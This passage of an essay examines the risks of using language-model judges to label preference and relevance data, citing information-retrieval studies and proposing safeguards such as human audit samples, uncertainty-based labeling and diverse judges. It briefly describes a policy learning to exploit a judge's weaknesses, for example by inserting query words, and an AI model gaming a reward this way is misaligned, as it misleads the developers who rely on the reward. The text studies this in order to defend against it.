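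Using one judge also means that individual tastes no longer average out, as they do across a varied group of annotators. Suppose each annotator likes or dislikes bullet points enough to shift the log-odds of a choice by typically 0.5, in either direction. Across 100 annotators these tastes largely cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.5 ÷ √100, or 0.05. If a single model with an equally strong taste labels every pair, the full 0.5 stays in the data however many pairs it labels, and policy training then amplifies it.

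Judges also have weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit. Balog and colleagues cite an experiment by Alaofi and others in which most models were prone to accept irrelevant passages containing query words inserted at random. A website owner has to look for such a trick, but a policy can produce one by chance during training, and the reward then makes it more common.

The ceiling also applies to language model judges. If a judge can't detect that one response is better than another, a policy can't learn from that judge's labels to prefer the better one. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, a judge often missed corrected errors.

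The best defence of model-made labels is that the judge is often much more capable than the model being trained. Thomas and colleagues make this argument for search, where a large model's labels can train a cheaper ranker, and copying the large model's quirks may then do little harm. The argument is reasonable when a small model learns from a large one, but much less reassuring for a developer's strongest model, which has no better judge to learn from.

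### Safeguards that could carry over

The most useful safeguard is a sample of human judgments. Each week, trained assessors at Bing re-label some of the items the model recently judged, and the company investigates any shift in how often the assessors and the model disagree. It also has the model repeatedly re-label a fixed set of queries, which would reveal a change in the model itself.

For preference labels, the sample should show how often the judge errs and in which direction. A developer could take 400 random pairs in which one response comes from the judge's own family of models, and have annotators label them too. If the annotators and the judge disagree on about 30 percent of pairs, the estimated difference between the win rates they give that family has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point bias but not a 2-point one.

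People can also label the documents the model is least sure about. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2025), Takehi, Sakai, Voorhees and Soboroff start with those for which the model's two most likely grades are closest in probability. Each human label helps correct the model's probabilities. If documents the model rates 80 percent likely to be relevant turn out to be relevant only half the time, people label more of those next. When the labeling budget runs out, the corrected model labels the rest. On four TREC collections, this method beat the alternatives at almost every budget.

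The method should transfer easily to preference pairs, where the uncertain cases are those near 50 percent. But it could miss errors the judge makes confidently, such as always choosing the more flattering response, so a developer would still need some pairs chosen at random.

Keeping the judge separate from the systems under test is hard. Balog and colleagues recommend using several judges from different model families, which should dilute any one model's bias toward its own family. It won't remove biases that all the judges share, and Faggioli and colleagues warn that models trained on similar web text may make similar judgments. In preference work, the developer should at least avoid using the same model to label the training pairs and to evaluate the finished policy. The experiment on diverse values used GPT-4o for both.

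Balog and colleagues also advise using the same judge and prompt for every system in a comparison, and not using a model to fill gaps in human judgments. Otherwise a lenient model might judge most of a new system's results, while stricter human assessors judged the older systems' results. Preference datasets have the same problem if human annotators label one model's responses and a model judge labels another's. Recording who or what made each label, including the judge's version and prompt, would let a developer check for this.

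Finally, a judge needs to be tested on the best systems, because a judge with a high tau over a wide range of systems can still rank the top few incorrectly. The equivalent test for a reward model trained on a judge's labels is to have people compare the responses that the reward model scores highest.
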